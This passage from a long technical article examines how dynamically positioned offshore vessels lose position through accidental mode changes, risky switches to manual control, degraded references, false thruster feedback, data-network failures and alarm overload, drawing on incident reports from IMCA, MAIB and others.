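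As on the rig, the operator noticed a consequence of the change. Standby mode had dropped the references, but the investigation found that the operator did not recognise the signs of standby. The response still worked this time. The operator switched to a second DP station, the references recalibrated and automatic control resumed.

IMCA's main lesson from the case is the importance of full attention at the DP desk, particularly for senior staff. It also reports recommendations for safeguards against accidental mode changes and for a second means of alerting operators when the vessel moves off position during such a change. These recommendations are more convincing than the main lesson because, without an alarm, the only protection was a person watching a display. NOPSEMA had warned nine years earlier that monitoring is "not a human strength" and that people are much better at solving a problem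 once something has alerted them to it.

In the other case, from IMCA's *Worst case failure preparedness* (2025), an alarm sounded for one of the vessel's six thrusters and the DP operator pressed a button to mute it. The vessel went into independent joystick mode, and commands from the DP desk stopped reaching the thrusters. The operator tried to restore DP, but the system did not respond. When the vessel drifted past its red limit, the crew started the emergency disconnect. The thrusters came back only when the vessel was more than 100 metres from its set point.

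The operator insisted on having pressed only the silence button. According to IMCA, that should not have been enough to change the mode, because the thruster panel had a custom safeguard that required a double push on the mode button and on a separate "Allow" button at the same time. That is difficult to do by accident while muting an alarm, but the manufacturers investigated and found no clear mechanical or electrical cause either.

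If the operator was right, the panel changed mode on its own or in response to the wrong button, and the fault is still unknown. If the operator was wrong, he or she caused the accident despite a two-button safeguard and did not remember doing so. The recommendations covered both possibilities. They called for a cover on the panels and for the removal of the "Allow" function, because it was left over from an older generation of equipment and was not the manufacturer's standard solution. The recommendation to remove the function suggests some doubt about the panel, but it does not prove that the panel was at fault.

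The "Allow" button may also explain why the operator could not restore DP. If every change of mode needed two buttons, so did the change back, and an operator who did not know the mode had changed would have had no reason to press them. For the same reason, nobody would have thought to use the independent joystick, which should have been able to steer the vessel if it really was in joystick mode. IMCA criticised the crew because neither the operator nor the electrician tried the backup DP system, but its account does not establish whether the backup could have controlled the thrusters.

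### Operator error or design error?

IMCA listed "human factor" as the main cause of the incident on the vessel with the water hose, because someone double-pressed the manual button. It listed "computer" as the secondary cause, because the system gave no notification of the change. The same event would have counted as a computer failure in the statistics if IMCA had reversed the two causes.

There is a reasonable case for blaming the operators. Hadfield says that putting anything down on a DP desk is recognised bad practice. The drillship's operator did not look at the button before pressing it, and one of the senior operators in the 2025 cases had left the desk against orders. Most DP operators work with the same buttons for years without accidentally switching anything off.

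This defence is hard to sustain because a reasonably probable inadvertent act counts as a single fault on class 2 and 3 vessels. IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels with Dynamic Positioning Systems* (1994) already included this rule, which the 2017 guidelines repeat. Designers of vessels built since July 1994 have therefore had to plan for inadvertent acts as they would for a failed generator. When a class 2 vessel drifts away after a generator fails, investigators ask why the design allowed it, and the rule requires them to ask the same when the cause is a notepad. Regulators did not give the vessels' classes in their accounts of the three incidents, but drilling and diving vessels are usually class 2 or 3.

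Manufacturers answered that the buttons needed two presses. According to Hadfield, one manufacturer wrote to its customers in March 2018 that the double push had been an accepted barrier for decades and that any further protection was up to the owner. On this view, an accidental change of mode takes two inadvertent acts, and the rule covers only one.

That argument depends on the two presses being independent. Suppose, for illustration, that something touches the button by accident once in 1,000 watches. If a second press were a separate accident with the same probability, both would happen in about one watch in a million. But if half of all accidental contacts produce two presses, the vessel loses DP once in 2,000 watches, so requiring a double push only halves the risk.

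The incidents suggest that a single movement often causes both presses. A notepad being put down or an elbow can press a button twice, and IMO's rule is about acts, so this counts as one act. On the supply vessel with the radio handset, the recorded data showed two almost simultaneous taps, although the crew could not reproduce the effect with the handset afterwards. Silencing alarms carries the same risk. IMCA's *Inadvertent act causes loss of DP, once again!* (2025) points out that operators sometimes press the silence button several times, and if their finger is on the wrong button, they can press that one twice.

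IMO gives no figure for "reasonably probable", so whether such an act qualifies is a matter of judgement. But after the 2009 incident on the Australian vessel, its owner could hardly have called a repeat improbable, and by 2018 the industry had at least a dozen examples. An article from the Nautical Institute, the professional body for mariners, discusses the regulators' findings and uses the phrase "design-induced operator error", which fairly describes the accidental presses.

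Being slow to notice the active mode is a separate failure, covered by a separate guideline. Since 1994, IMO has asked vessels of every class to display the active mode clearly. Hadfield found that the rig did not comply. NOPSEMA's 2018 survey of vessels in Australian waters found that most had some visual notification of a mode change, but noted that a less experienced operator could easily miss it.

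Bad design is only part of the explanation. The senior operator's absence from the desk was not a design fault, and a crew who had practised an unexpected change to manual might have checked the mode sooner. That is presumably why the rig's owner added the scenario to its drills. IMO's rule on single acts covers only accidental ones, so it offers no protection when an operator decides that DP has failed and deliberately switches to manual.

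## Why can taking manual control make things worse?

A class 2 supply vessel was unloading cargo on the upwind side of a fixed platform when one of its two stern thrusters failed. The vessel held position, as a class 2 vessel should, but it had lost its redundancy, so the crew stopped work and prepared to leave the 500-metre safety zone around the platform. After consulting the master, the operator switched from DP to manual control. The vessel then drifted into the platform, making light contact. According to IMCA's *Switching to manual mode caused loss of position* (2018), deselecting automatic control had set the thruster commands to zero.

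### What happens to the thrust

While DP holds a vessel still, its thrust balances the force of the wind, waves and current. If the thrust stops, that force immediately starts to accelerate the vessel. Suppose, for illustration, that a 5,000-tonne vessel is under a steady load of 200 kilonewtons (kN):

acceleration = force ÷ mass = 200,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.04 metres per second squared

distance = ½ × acceleration × time²

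| Time without thrust | Distance moved | Speed reached | Total distance if the operator then applies 300 kN | Total distance if the operator then applies 400 kN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 m | 0.4 m/s | 6 m | 4 m |
| 20 seconds | 8 m | 0.8 m/s | 24 m | 16 m |
| 30 seconds | 18 m | 1.2 m/s | 54 m | 36 m |

These figures leave out drag and added mass (the water a hull pushes along as it moves), so a real vessel would not move as far.

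Applying the same 200 kN that DP had been using will not stop the vessel. That thrust only balances the load, so the vessel keeps moving at the speed it has picked up. Slowing it takes extra thrust, and it continues towards the obstacle while it slows. Fiander describes a supply vessel working 10 to 15 metres from a rig. At that distance, the vessel in the example would hit the rig if 20 seconds passed before the operator applied thrust, even at twice the level DP had used.

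The supply vessel's system was not unusual in this respect. MAIB's *SBS Typhoon* (2011), a report by Britain's marine accident investigators, describes a Kongsberg system with a selector switch for DP, manual and joystick control. Turning the switch away from DP set the propellers and thrusters to zero pitch (the blade angle that produces no thrust) and centred the rudders. They stayed that way until the new control station was in command and someone changed a setting.

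### Why doesn't the thrust carry over?

Control engineers call a switch "bumpless transfer" if the command sent to the machinery doesn't jump. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) applies the term to switching from manual to automatic control, switching between controllers, and changing a controller's settings while it is running.

The usual way to keep the switch smooth is to start the new controller from the old one's output. When switching from manual to automatic, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends storing the person's current command in the controller's memory, as if the controller had issued it. If the process is steady and the controller has an integrator (a part that adds up past errors and so retains the effort needed to hold steady), its output will soon match the person's last command. *$\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control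 of Wind Turbines* (2025) uses a related method for a turbine with two controllers running in parallel. At the moment of switching, the method calculates a starting state for the incoming controller that keeps the change smooth.

DP computers can transfer control smoothly to each other. IMCA (2020) describes a vessel on which one computer froze and the automatic changeover failed. After maintenance, the crew simulated a changeover and confirmed that the transfer was bumpless. IMO also asks for smooth transfer, but in a paragraph about redundant components that take over without operator action.

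Transfer to a person is harder because the lever's position may not match the thrust the vessel needs. A control system can apply that position as soon as the lever's station takes command. MAIB's *Safety flyer to the shipping industry* (2024) describes a non-DP accident that happened this way on the fishing vessel Kirkella. The pitch lever on the bridge was at zero and the one in the engine control room was at 100% ahead. When control passed to the engine control room, the propeller went to full ahead and the vessel hit a tug, which partially sank. The manufacturer had supplied more than 4,000 of these control systems, most of them without the optional interlocks that prevent a transfer between mismatched levers.

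Another option is to hold DP's last thrust until the person moves a control. That would probably have kept the supply vessel in place for a while, since the weather was within its limits. In a drive-off, however, that thrust is pushing the vessel away, and holding it would prolong the emergency. The designer has to choose without knowing whether the operator will be escaping a drive-off, where zero thrust is the better starting point, or leaving a DP system that still works, where it is the worse one.

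### Too little thrust, or thrust in the wrong direction

The loss of thrust explains why the supply vessel started to move, but not why the crew failed to stop it. IMCA blamed the operator's lack of knowledge of the system, and noted that the vessel's DP manual did not explain how changing modes would affect position keeping. Fiander considers the exact cause unclear and suggests that the operator may have applied too little thrust, been slow to apply it, pushed a lever the wrong way, or tried to steer from a station that was not in command.

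Before the switch, the DP console would have displayed the thrust needed to hold position, so the operator could have noted it. Reproducing that thrust by hand was harder, because the DP software had been dividing it among the remaining thrusters. The operator now had to do this with manual levers and only one of the two stern thrusters.

MAIB's *Heavy contact by Skandi Foula with OMS Resolution* (2011) shows how a manual correction can create a new problem. The Skandi Foula, a supply vessel, was moving between berths in Aberdeen and was not using DP. Its chief officer was used to a joystick and had little experience of controlling swivelling thrusters separately. Each burst of power to move the stern away from one moored ship brought it closer to another and pushed the vessel ahead. The vessel's speed rose from under 2 knots to over 4, and it hit a third ship.

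An operator who applies thrust in the wrong direction does more harm than one who applies none. In the example above, 200 kN applied the wrong way would double the acceleration, and the vessel would cover the first 8 metres in 14 seconds instead of 20. IMCA's reports do not confirm that this happened on the supply vessel. On the cargo ship Saffier, which was not using DP either, the master was unfamiliar with the pitch control and increased the ship's sternway while trying to regain control, according to MAIB's *Failure of controllable pitch propeller on general cargo vessel Saffier*.

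The manual controls can also be faulty. IMCA's *Know your equipment, or at least where to find the answers* (2026) describes a joystick that commanded 10% power ahead when it was at zero. The vessel was in an anchorage for a software update, and its records showed that the joystick had needed recalibrating after every previous update. If the crew had missed the fault, the vessel could have kept moving ahead after an operator later took over close to a platform and let go of the joystick.

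### The wrong control station

On the SBS Typhoon, the chief officer gave the right command, but the controls had no effect. The vessel was alongside in Aberdeen for trials of a new DP system, which had been set up with the wrong type of signal. When the officer selected DP, both propellers went to full ahead. The officer reportedly switched back to manual within seconds and set both levers to 50–60% astern, but the vessel kept moving ahead and struck two other vessels.

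MAIB tested the controls, found no defects and concluded that the switch must have stayed on DP, where the levers did nothing. Investigators also found that the switch positions did not line up with the illuminated labels beside them. MAIB did not name this as a cause, but it could explain why an officer would believe the switch was on manual.

In IMCA's December 2025 case, the drilling vessel that went into independent joystick mode had the opposite problem. Its operator was at the DP desk while another station had command.

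### The wrong sequence of modes

Switching to a safer mode can also cause trouble. In 2023 a construction vessel was running two generators while transferring people to an offshore structure. Someone changed its power management system from "Closed" to "CAM Island", a setting that uses four generators for critical work. The vessel did not have enough thrust until the extra generators were available, and it moved about 5 metres. The operator changed the setting back and the vessel stabilised.

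DP stayed in control throughout, so this was not a takeover. IMCA thought the vessel should have been in "CAM Island" from the start. Once the crew realised it was not, they should have stopped the transfer, moved to a safe location, changed the setting and resumed work. The supply vessel's crew similarly needed to move away in DP before changing mode.

An operator can also make a mistake when switching back to automatic control. In IMCA's *Vessel collision with wind turbine* (2020), an officer double-tapped the button for full automatic control after moving away from a turbine, but left the desk without checking that the mode had changed. The mode had not changed, and six minutes later the vessel drifted into the turbine at 1.1 knots.

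Even a justified takeover can fail because of the control mode the operator chooses. A supply vessel approaching a North Sea installation lost its position references, and DP began thrusting towards the installation to correct an error that existed only in its calculations. The operator saw the movement through the window and took over with the joystick but left the heading on automatic. According to the Marine Safety Forum's industry safety alert *Vessel Allision with Installation* (2024), the heading control had priority, which reduced the thrust available for moving away. The vessel's momentum and the swell also carried it towards the installation, and it struck one of the legs. Full manual control might have freed more thrust, but the operator would also have had to control the heading.

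### Two collisions with minutes to spare

IMCA's *Switching from auto DP to IJS mode caused loss of control* (2018) describes a vessel that was moving away from a wind turbine in automatic DP when its operator switched to the independent joystick. The vessel was about 120 metres from the turbine in a 28-knot wind. The thruster commands went to zero, the wind pushed the vessel back, and the crew regained control too late to avoid a collision. Extensive tests afterwards found no technical defects.

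The crew probably had minutes to apply thrust, so a few seconds without it do not explain this collision. Drifting 120 metres would take about three and a half minutes at 1.1 knots, the speed at which the other vessel hit its turbine, although the wind was strong and the speeds may have differed.

IMCA's findings suggest why they did not use that time well. The master had misjudged how the systems would behave during the change, and the procedure for handing over between officers was unclear to those involved. If two officers each thought the other had the joystick, nobody would have applied thrust. IMCA does not establish that this happened or who was at which controls, but an unclear handover between people is especially dangerous when the thrusters need a command to produce thrust. On the Skandi Foula, the master similarly passed control to the chief officer without a proper briefing,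 then stayed at the other end of the bridge.

The crew had even more time in a case from IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01/21* (2021). A class 2 vessel was beside a rig with a diver in the water. The weather was light, with an 11-knot wind and a 0.6-knot current. The vessel's satellite references became unreliable, and by 08:09 it had no position reference in use. The operator asked for the diver to surface, and the master took the joystick. The vessel hit the rig at 08:20, after 11 minutes under joystick control.

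IMCA said the reason for the contact was unclear and, without more detail, assumed that the people at the controls lacked manoeuvring skill. Another possible explanation is that the crew were reluctant to move the vessel far or fast because the diver was still in the water. The crew had recalibrated both satellite references by 08:16, but the vessel was still in joystick mode at 08:20. They may have had good reason to distrust references that had just failed, but IMCA did not report whether they considered returning to automatic control.

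### When manual control worked

Fiander describes a tanker master who rightly took over without understanding what DP was doing. The tanker was loading about 70 metres behind a floating production vessel when a software fault made it creep forward. Alarms sounded, but none identified the fault. When the gap had closed to 45 metres, DP commanded full astern. When the tanker was back at 70 metres, DP commanded full ahead, which looked like the start of a drive-off. The master switched to manual and moved clear.

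DP may have commanded full ahead only to stop the tanker moving backwards past its normal distance. Even so, the master was right to act without a diagnosis, because the tanker had already come 25 metres too close under DP and the master knew which direction led away from danger.

Several other crews also recovered by taking over:

- A vessel with a hose connected to an installation drove off after its operator ordered two one-metre moves a few seconds apart. The DP system showed the new position as zero latitude and longitude. IMCA (2020) records that the crew took the independent joystick at 13:35 and had control by 13:36, with only 4 knots of wind.
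- A vessel following a pipelayer lost all six thrusters from DP control and drifted towards it. In IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 02/23* (2023), the crew got two thrusters working in manual and steered clear.
- A service vessel drifted against a platform's gangway after a thruster failed. The DP joystick responded slowly, but the master was already at the manual console and moved the vessel away, according to IMCA's *Case Study*. The gangway had snagged on the stern and came loose from the platform.

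In these cases, DP had already lost control of the vessel or was pushing it the wrong way, so the crews had little useful thrust to lose by switching to manual control. On the supply vessel with the failed stern thruster, DP was still counteracting the wind, so switching could remove a great deal of useful thrust.

Because crews have little reason to report a routine switch to manual, these cases can't show how often takeovers fail.

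### When should an operator stay in automatic?

Staying in automatic can also be a mistake. Fiander contrasts the successful tanker master with another whose vessel had lost everything except one main propeller. DP could not control the tanker with that propeller alone, but it kept issuing commands, and at 149 metres from the production vessel it commanded full ahead. The master took the joystick at 37 metres, too late to avoid a collision at 2.4 knots.

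In 2011, the supply vessel Maersk Detector was loading pipe from a rig off Newfoundland when it began moving towards the rig from about 15 metres away. The master used DP to command a 4-metre move away from the rig, but the vessel kept coming. The master decided against manual control because the pipe was still attached to the rig's crane, and pulling on it might have brought the crane down. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M11N0047* found that when the vessel hit the rig, its main propellers were at less than 5% of their maximum thrust and its swivelling bow thruster was at just over 40%. Investigators could not fully explain why DP had not used more thrust. They thought there had been time for coordinated action, including an emergency release of the load, which would have removed the master's reason for staying in automatic.

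The decision to leave automatic control should therefore depend more on whether DP can still hold the vessel or move it away than on whether a component has failed. If the position is stable and the remaining thrusters can cope, the operator should usually use DP to move to open water before changing mode. IMCA believed the supply vessel could have left the platform this way without harm.

Switching to manual control beside the platform delayed the supply vessel's departure. One argument for taking over sooner is that a second failure might have forced the crew to take control with even fewer thrusters and no time to prepare, but that risk was a reason to leave quickly.

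If DP is driving the vessel towards danger, or can no longer get enough thrust to hold it in position, waiting only leaves less room to recover. Manual levers help when they can still control thrusters that DP can't, as they did beside the pipelayer, but they can't make a weak thruster stronger. In a case from IMCA's *DP management*, a diving vessel's stern thrusters were producing little thrust when the crew switched to the DP joystick, which relied on the same thrusters.

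An operator who has time before a takeover can note the thrust DP is using, confirm which station will have command and agree who will take the controls. After the Kirkella accident, MAIB advised crews to match the settings at both stations before transferring control. That may not be enough on a system like the SBS Typhoon's, which kept the thrust at zero until someone changed a setting, because a lever already in the right place might produce no thrust until the operator moved it.

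IMCA's *Auto/manual* (2025) notes that many reports involve people switching running equipment to local or manual control without knowing the effects. It sets out a drill in which crews learn how their own vessel behaves by making these switches on purpose, one system at a time, in open water where the vessel has room to move.

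## What does the operator see when the system is failing but still running?

An operator can only follow the advice to stay in automatic while DP can still hold the vessel if the signs of trouble are visible. In a degraded mode, DP keeps running with lost equipment, bad data or reduced capability, and the mode display may look just as it did before the fault. What else the operator sees depends on what has failed:

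| What has failed | What the screen may show | What the vessel does |
|---|---|---|
| One position reference | A dropout alarm | Usually holds position on the others |
| All position references | A steady position, calculated from the model | Drifts, slowly at first in calm conditions |
| Several references, in the same way | Healthy references and a small position error | Moves to a false position |
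| A thruster | A thruster alarm | Holds position if enough thrust remains |
| The feedback from a thruster | A thruster that appears to obey its commands | Drifts or turns for no obvious reason |
| The control network | Many alarms at once, and thrusters no longer ready for DP | Drifts with the weather |

### Losing the references

Position references often give some warning before they fail. The diving vessel that hit a rig after 11 minutes under joystick control had alarms for 17 minutes before the master took over, according to the timeline in IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin* (2021). One of its two satellite references became noisy at 07:52, and the alarms were still intermittent when the diver entered the water at 07:56. The other satellite reference raised an alarm at 08:08, and a minute later DP had no reference in use. The vessel had started the dive with an acoustic and a radar reference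 on standby. Hurlen and colleagues report that IMCA had noticed more operators selecting only one type of reference, usually satellite.

How long DP can hold position on its model alone depends on how accurately the model estimates the force of the weather. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 10 kN for the 5,000-tonne vessel in the earlier example, which was under a load of 200 kN. The unbalanced force accelerates the vessel at 0.002 metres per second squared. Ignoring drag, the vessel moves 3.6 metres in one minute, 14 metres in two and 90 metres in five. The screen can show the vessel at its set point the whole time, because the displayed position comes from the same model.

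IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 03-24* (2024) describes how a class 2 supply vessel lost four working references within seconds, in a case titled "There – but not really there". The vessel was handling cargo on the sheltered side of an offshore installation, in a 28-knot wind and a 3.2-metre swell. It had often moved 3 to 5 metres off position, which the master and operators accepted because any drift would take it away from the installation.

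At 10:08 the vessel moved about 2 metres off position, and each position reference in turn raised a prediction error alarm. The vessel began to drift astern, and the operator watched the screen and waited for the thrusters to bring it back, but it kept moving. The references still appeared to be online. When the vessel sped up, the operator took surge and sway out of automatic control, which set off a position dropout alarm, and used the DP joystick to move clear.

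The references had been right. A train of waves had pushed the vessel off position faster than the model predicted. DP rejects any reference that differs from the model's prediction by more than a set limit, in this case 5 metres. The limit protects the vessel from a faulty reference, but here it excluded all four correct ones and left DP with a wrong estimate.

The correction rule from the start of the report shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose K is 0.2, the computer makes one correction a second, and the model predicts that the vessel will stay still. If waves push the vessel at 1.5 metres per second, the gap between measurement and prediction is 1.5 metres at the first correction, then 2.7, 3.7, 4.4 and 5.04 metres at the next four. At the fifth correction, every accurate reference is outside the limit. A real DP system also estimates speed, so it can follow faster movements, but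 the version on this vessel had a known weakness in wave trains.

The operator could have found the problem in the alarm list, which included "No reference system". But the screen showed only one line of alarms at a time, and the operator had accepted several in quick succession without opening the full list. IMCA considered the joystick a valid choice. The crew could also have recalibrated the references, or waited 30 seconds for DP to report the dropout and recalibrate them automatically. Waiting is safe only if the vessel has room to drift, and on the other side of the installation the same waves could have caused a collision.

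A crew can handle the loss of position references more easily when they have already decided which ones the job requires. IMCA's *Holding position, losing references* describes a vessel approaching a production vessel in a long swell that made it roll by up to 15–20 degrees. Both references that measured its position relative to the production vessel became unstable. The satellite references still worked, but the crew abandoned the approach because close work required the relative ones.

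### When the references agree on the wrong position

A DP system can detect a bad reference by comparing it with the others, but this fails if several are wrong in the same way. IMCA noted that thruster activity increased before the drive-off on the diving vessel whose two acoustic references drifted together. An operator who sees the thrusters working harder in unchanged weather has reason to doubt the references, even if no reference alarm has sounded.

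Heading data can fail in the same way. IMCA's *Loss of DP position caused by incorrect gyro heading* (2008) describes a vessel whose gyrocompasses all corrected their readings with the same false satellite data. In IMCA's *Loss of gyro input causes loss of position*, two gyros dropped out through a shared fault, and the DP system then rejected the third because its reading was too far from the estimated heading. That gyro had a constant offset from the others, which the crew should have found and corrected earlier.

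A reference can also cause trouble when it returns. In "Line of sight", another case in IMCA's 2024 bulletin, a crane blocked the laser between a vessel and a reflector on a wind turbine. The vessel held position on its other two references. When the crane moved away, the laser appeared to recover, but it had locked on to a different reflector with a similar range, bearing and signal strength, and DP moved the vessel 4.5 metres. The crew repeated the sequence several times with the same result. When they deselected the laser after it lost the signal, and reselected it only once it was stable, the vessel stayed in place.

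Position references also depend on other sensors. IMCA's *Network issues, not a thing of the past* (2026) summarises "Lost in calibration", a case IMCA published in October 2026. The DP system's attitude data degraded during calibration of a sensor that measures the vessel's roll and pitch. Shortly afterwards, the vessel raised an off-position warning, then an off-position alarm.

A real movement or false measurements could cause both alarms. If the roll reading is wrong by 2 degrees, the correction for a satellite antenna 30 metres above the vessel's reference point is wrong by about 1 metre. The same roll error shifts the position from an acoustic system that measures the direction of a transponder by about 3.5 metres if the transponder is 100 metres below the hull, and by about 35 metres if it is 1,000 metres below. If several references use the same roll sensor, they will shift together.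 DP may then move the vessel to correct a position error that does not exist.

### When the thruster display is wrong

DP systems compare each thruster's command with feedback from the thruster and raise an alarm if the two do not match. In IMCA's *Thruster feedback incident*, the feedback was false but appeared to follow the commands, so the alarm did not sound, even though the crew had recently tested and adjusted it. The vessel became unstable, and the crew found it very hard to work out what to do.

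False feedback also explains why the diving vessel mentioned earlier had so little thrust at its stern. IMCA reports that one thruster in a group was pushing in the opposite direction to that shown on the DP display. If it should have been pushing 100 kN one way but was pushing 100 kN the other, the vessel was 200 kN short. Because DP labels any unexplained force as "current", a sudden change in the displayed current while the sea looks the same may be a clue to such a fault.

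A thruster can also be running but deliver little thrust. Havtil's *Equinor Statfjord A investigation of collision by vessel* reports that the Sjoborg had lost power to two of its three bow thrusters when it struck Statfjord A. Nepal and Gudmestad's *Alarm Handling Onboard Vessels Operating in DP Mode* adds that a load-reduction function had limited all the thrusters to 10–15% of their maximum output. An operator who counted the thrusters still running would have greatly overestimated the available thrust.

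### One more failure

Consequence analysis tests whether a class 2 or 3 vessel could hold position after its worst single failure, so the alarm can sound while nothing looks wrong. Suppose a vessel has six thrusters of 100 kN each, in two groups of three with separate power supplies. The worst single failure stops one group and leaves 300 kN. In a 30-knot wind, the vessel needs 250 kN to hold position, so it passes the test. The force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so at 33 knots the vessel needs about 303 kN and the alarm sounds. The vessel is still on position and using about half its thrust.

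The alarm comes sooner if a thruster has already failed. If one stops in the 30-knot wind, the other five can supply 500 kN, and the vessel needs 250 kN. But if the intact group then fails, only 200 kN remains. The consequence analysis warns that this second failure could leave too little thrust, while the position display still looks normal. Some operators also use a capability plot, which shows how well the vessel could hold position after the worst single failure and helps them choose a safer heading.

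Crews sometimes carry on after losing this margin. IMCA's *DP2 cargo vessel* describes a vessel whose crew could not select the starboard main propeller into DP. They approached a platform anyway for "urgent" cargo, using the port main propeller and two bow thrusters. Soon after they arrived, the port propeller failed and the vessel moved almost 50 metres before the crew steered it clear manually. IMCA's *Consequences of not following ASOG* describes an earlier warning on the service vessel that snagged a gangway, where DP had reported an intermittent fault in the thruster while the vessel was still getting into position. ASOG are the guidelines that set out when a crew should stop a particular job. The US Coast Guard advises crews to isolate a generator that triggers a critical alarm until they have found the problem, even if it seems to be working again.

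A warning may also come too late for the job in progress. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01/22* (2022) describes a class 3 vessel laying pipe in the North Sea as a storm approached. The crew planned to disconnect from the pipe by 22:00, about two hours before the worst weather, but the winch for lowering it broke down. Alarms showed that the thrusters were working close to their limits, and the consequence analysis alarm apparently sounded too. At 00:30, several large waves pushed the vessel 36 metres off position, and DP rejected every position reference, as on the supply vessel. The crew abandoned the pipe to the seabed. The warnings were correct, but the crew could not act on them in time because the vessel was still attached to the pipe.

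The shuttle tanker that was left with one propeller suffered a worse failure than it was designed to withstand. Fiander explains that the tanker had two main propellers, two bow thrusters and two stern thrusters, and that a partial blackout stopped one of each. The rest should have been enough to control the tanker, but the remaining bow and stern thrusters failed shortly afterwards. Their control signals came through a backup power supply connected to the switchboard that had blacked out, and its batteries did not take over because of faulty wiring, faulty batteries or both.

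The tanker stayed in DP with its one propeller running full astern, although it had no thrusters left to push the bow or stern sideways. It moved back until the hawser, the rope connecting it to the production vessel, was taut. DP then gave the full-ahead command that led to the collision, which happened 4 minutes 50 seconds after the failure. When the master took the joystick, 37 metres were left, which the tanker would have covered in 30 seconds at the speed of the collision.

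Fiander suggests that overconfidence in DP may have played a part. But the command to go ahead may also have looked reasonable at first, because the tanker was too far back and the hawser was under strain. A working DP system would also have moved the tanker forward, but it could then have stopped it. To see this difference, the crew had to consider whether the remaining propeller could control the tanker at all, instead of judging each command separately.

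### When the control network fails

The failure that came closest to killing someone occurred on 18 September 2012, while two divers were working inside a steel drilling structure on the seabed, about 90 metres below a diving vessel in the North Sea. It did not involve the thrusters or the references. IMCA's *Safety Flash 02/13* (2013) does not name the vessel, but Riviera's *HSE issues warning after DSV suffers DP incident* identifies it as the Bibby Topaz, a class 2 vessel.

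A user on a mariners' forum posted a timeline from the vessel's owner, Bibby Offshore, as *INCIDENT TIMELINE*. At 22:10, in a 30-knot wind, a series of DP alarms sounded on the bridge. The crew alerted the dive supervisor, who ordered the divers back to the bell. The vessel then began to drift. At about 22:12 one diver's umbilical, which had snagged on the structure, parted, cutting off his breathing gas, heating and communications. He switched to his emergency gas supply and returned to the top of the structure.

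The crew first tried to reselect the thrusters in DP, according to CADC's *Dynamically Positioned Vessel Run-off / Severance of Bell Diver's Umbilical* (2012), a summary from the Canadian diving contractors' association. Neither the thrusters nor the references responded, so the crew switched to manual control. They regained control at 22:17, by which time the vessel had drifted about 240 metres at an average of just over a knot. (Ocean News & Technology's *Bibby Offshore Provides Lifeline to Oil and Gas Industry* puts the distance at 190 metres.) The master had driven the vessel back near the structure by 22:40. The other diver got his unconscious colleague, Chris Lemons, into the bell at 22:48. Lemons soon came round and recovered fully.

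The contractor, the DP manufacturer, the classification society and the regulator investigated together. IMCA's account has the most detailed published findings. A data bus, the shared line that carries signals between the DP computers and the rest of the vessel, had jammed, and the control system had failed to detect it. The computers lost the data from the references and other sensors. The modules that passed on the thruster commands went into their failsafe state, which set every command to zero. Engineers on board confirmed that the thrusters were working. The investigators found a loose fuse connection and several earthing faults, but no definite cause of the jam.

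The vessel had two data buses so that one could take over if the other failed. *Warning to offshore industry on blocking of data communications* (HSE, 2013) explains that one module with access to both buses can block both if it keeps trying to transmit. IMO's rules already required that shared data connections in a class 2 vessel be unable to disable both control computers. A consequence analysis that assumed the loss of one group of thrusters could not have warned of this failure, because the vessel lost control of all of them.

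The crew were already trying to control the thrusters by hand at about 22:12, but did not regain control of the vessel until 22:17. The published accounts do not explain this delay. The crew probably needed part of that time to stop a ship already moving in a strong wind. They may also have had trouble getting the thrusters to respond.

A network fault in 2026 left another diving crew with only one way to take over. IMCA describes a class 3 vessel whose DP system lost control of all four running thrusters at 18:23, with two divers in the water. Numerous alarms sounded at once, and the captain tried the independent joystick, but the thrusters had gone into a backup state that allowed control only by the manual levers. The crew got automatic DP back after four minutes. The vessel had drifted 10 metres towards a platform about 93 metres away, in a wind of only 9 knots. Both divers returned safely.

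A safety function had caused the loss of control. Each thruster's main controller sent a regular signal to a backup controller, which took over if the signal stopped. A network disturbance delayed these signals for too long, so the backup controllers took one thruster after another out of DP, even though the main controllers had not failed. An operator who saw four thrusters drop out in turn would have struggled to tell this from a fault in the thrusters themselves.

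### Too many alarms, and too few

Both network failures set off many alarms at once, which DP operators regard as a common problem. Nepal and Gudmestad (2022) surveyed 40 operators and three simulator instructors. About 62% said they could not practically prioritise the alarms that mattered most for a critical operation, or that their system was too inflexible to allow it, while 25% were sure it could be done. Nepal and Gudmestad also found that one deviation often triggered alarms in every connected system, which led to "alarm fatigue". In an interview, one participant said crews turned alarms down when clients were on board.

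The survey was small and recorded opinions, so it can't show how often too many alarms lead to a loss of position. But the Sjoborg's alarms illustrate the complaint, because they reported the many consequences of one problem without identifying the problem. Fiander counted 12 alarms in a simulated drive-off that lasted 2 minutes 44 seconds, about one every 14 seconds. Some tankers have a dedicated drive-off alarm in the centre of the screen, but it can also sound when a position reference jumps and the vessel has not moved.

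Operators can also learn to ignore accurate alarms. IMCA's 2022 bulletin describes a supply vessel unloading pipe to a pipelay vessel while both moved ahead 25 metres at a time. Each time the crane lifted cargo, the load blocked the supply vessel's laser and microwave references and set off alarms. The operator cancelled these as normal, since the satellite references could take over. After about 20 lifts, the pipelay vessel's tall main crane blocked the satellite signals as well. The system should have raised a specific alarm for the loss of all references, but the operator did not realise what it meant. The vessel overshot by 7 metres before the operator took forward and backward movement out of automatic control and stopped it.

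The two crews discussed the overshoot and decided to continue. On the next move, the vessel overshot by 7 metres again, and only then left to investigate.

Hurlen and colleagues also found several incidents in IMCA's records in which an alarm should have sounded but did not. They reported that some alarms are so rare that operators do not understand them. In the simulator, they noticed that the screens might not give useful signs that the DP model was degraded or that its calculations no longer matched the measurements.

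The experienced operators who drifted after acknowledging a "model corrupt" alert had been correctly warned that they had to take manual control. But acknowledging the alert removed it from the screen while the model was still corrupt. Acknowledging an alarm only shows that someone has responded to it. If the alert is the only sign of the fault, an operator who acknowledges it and is then interrupted for a few seconds can return to a screen that looks normal. The trainer's account is second-hand and gives no numbers, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

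Adding information to the screen may not solve this. One of the operators Tone Martinsen interviewed about critical incidents said, "I had all the information, but I only used the thruster screen". Another operator told Hurlen and colleagues that people will not use information in a crisis unless it is already on display.

### Recovering without knowing the cause

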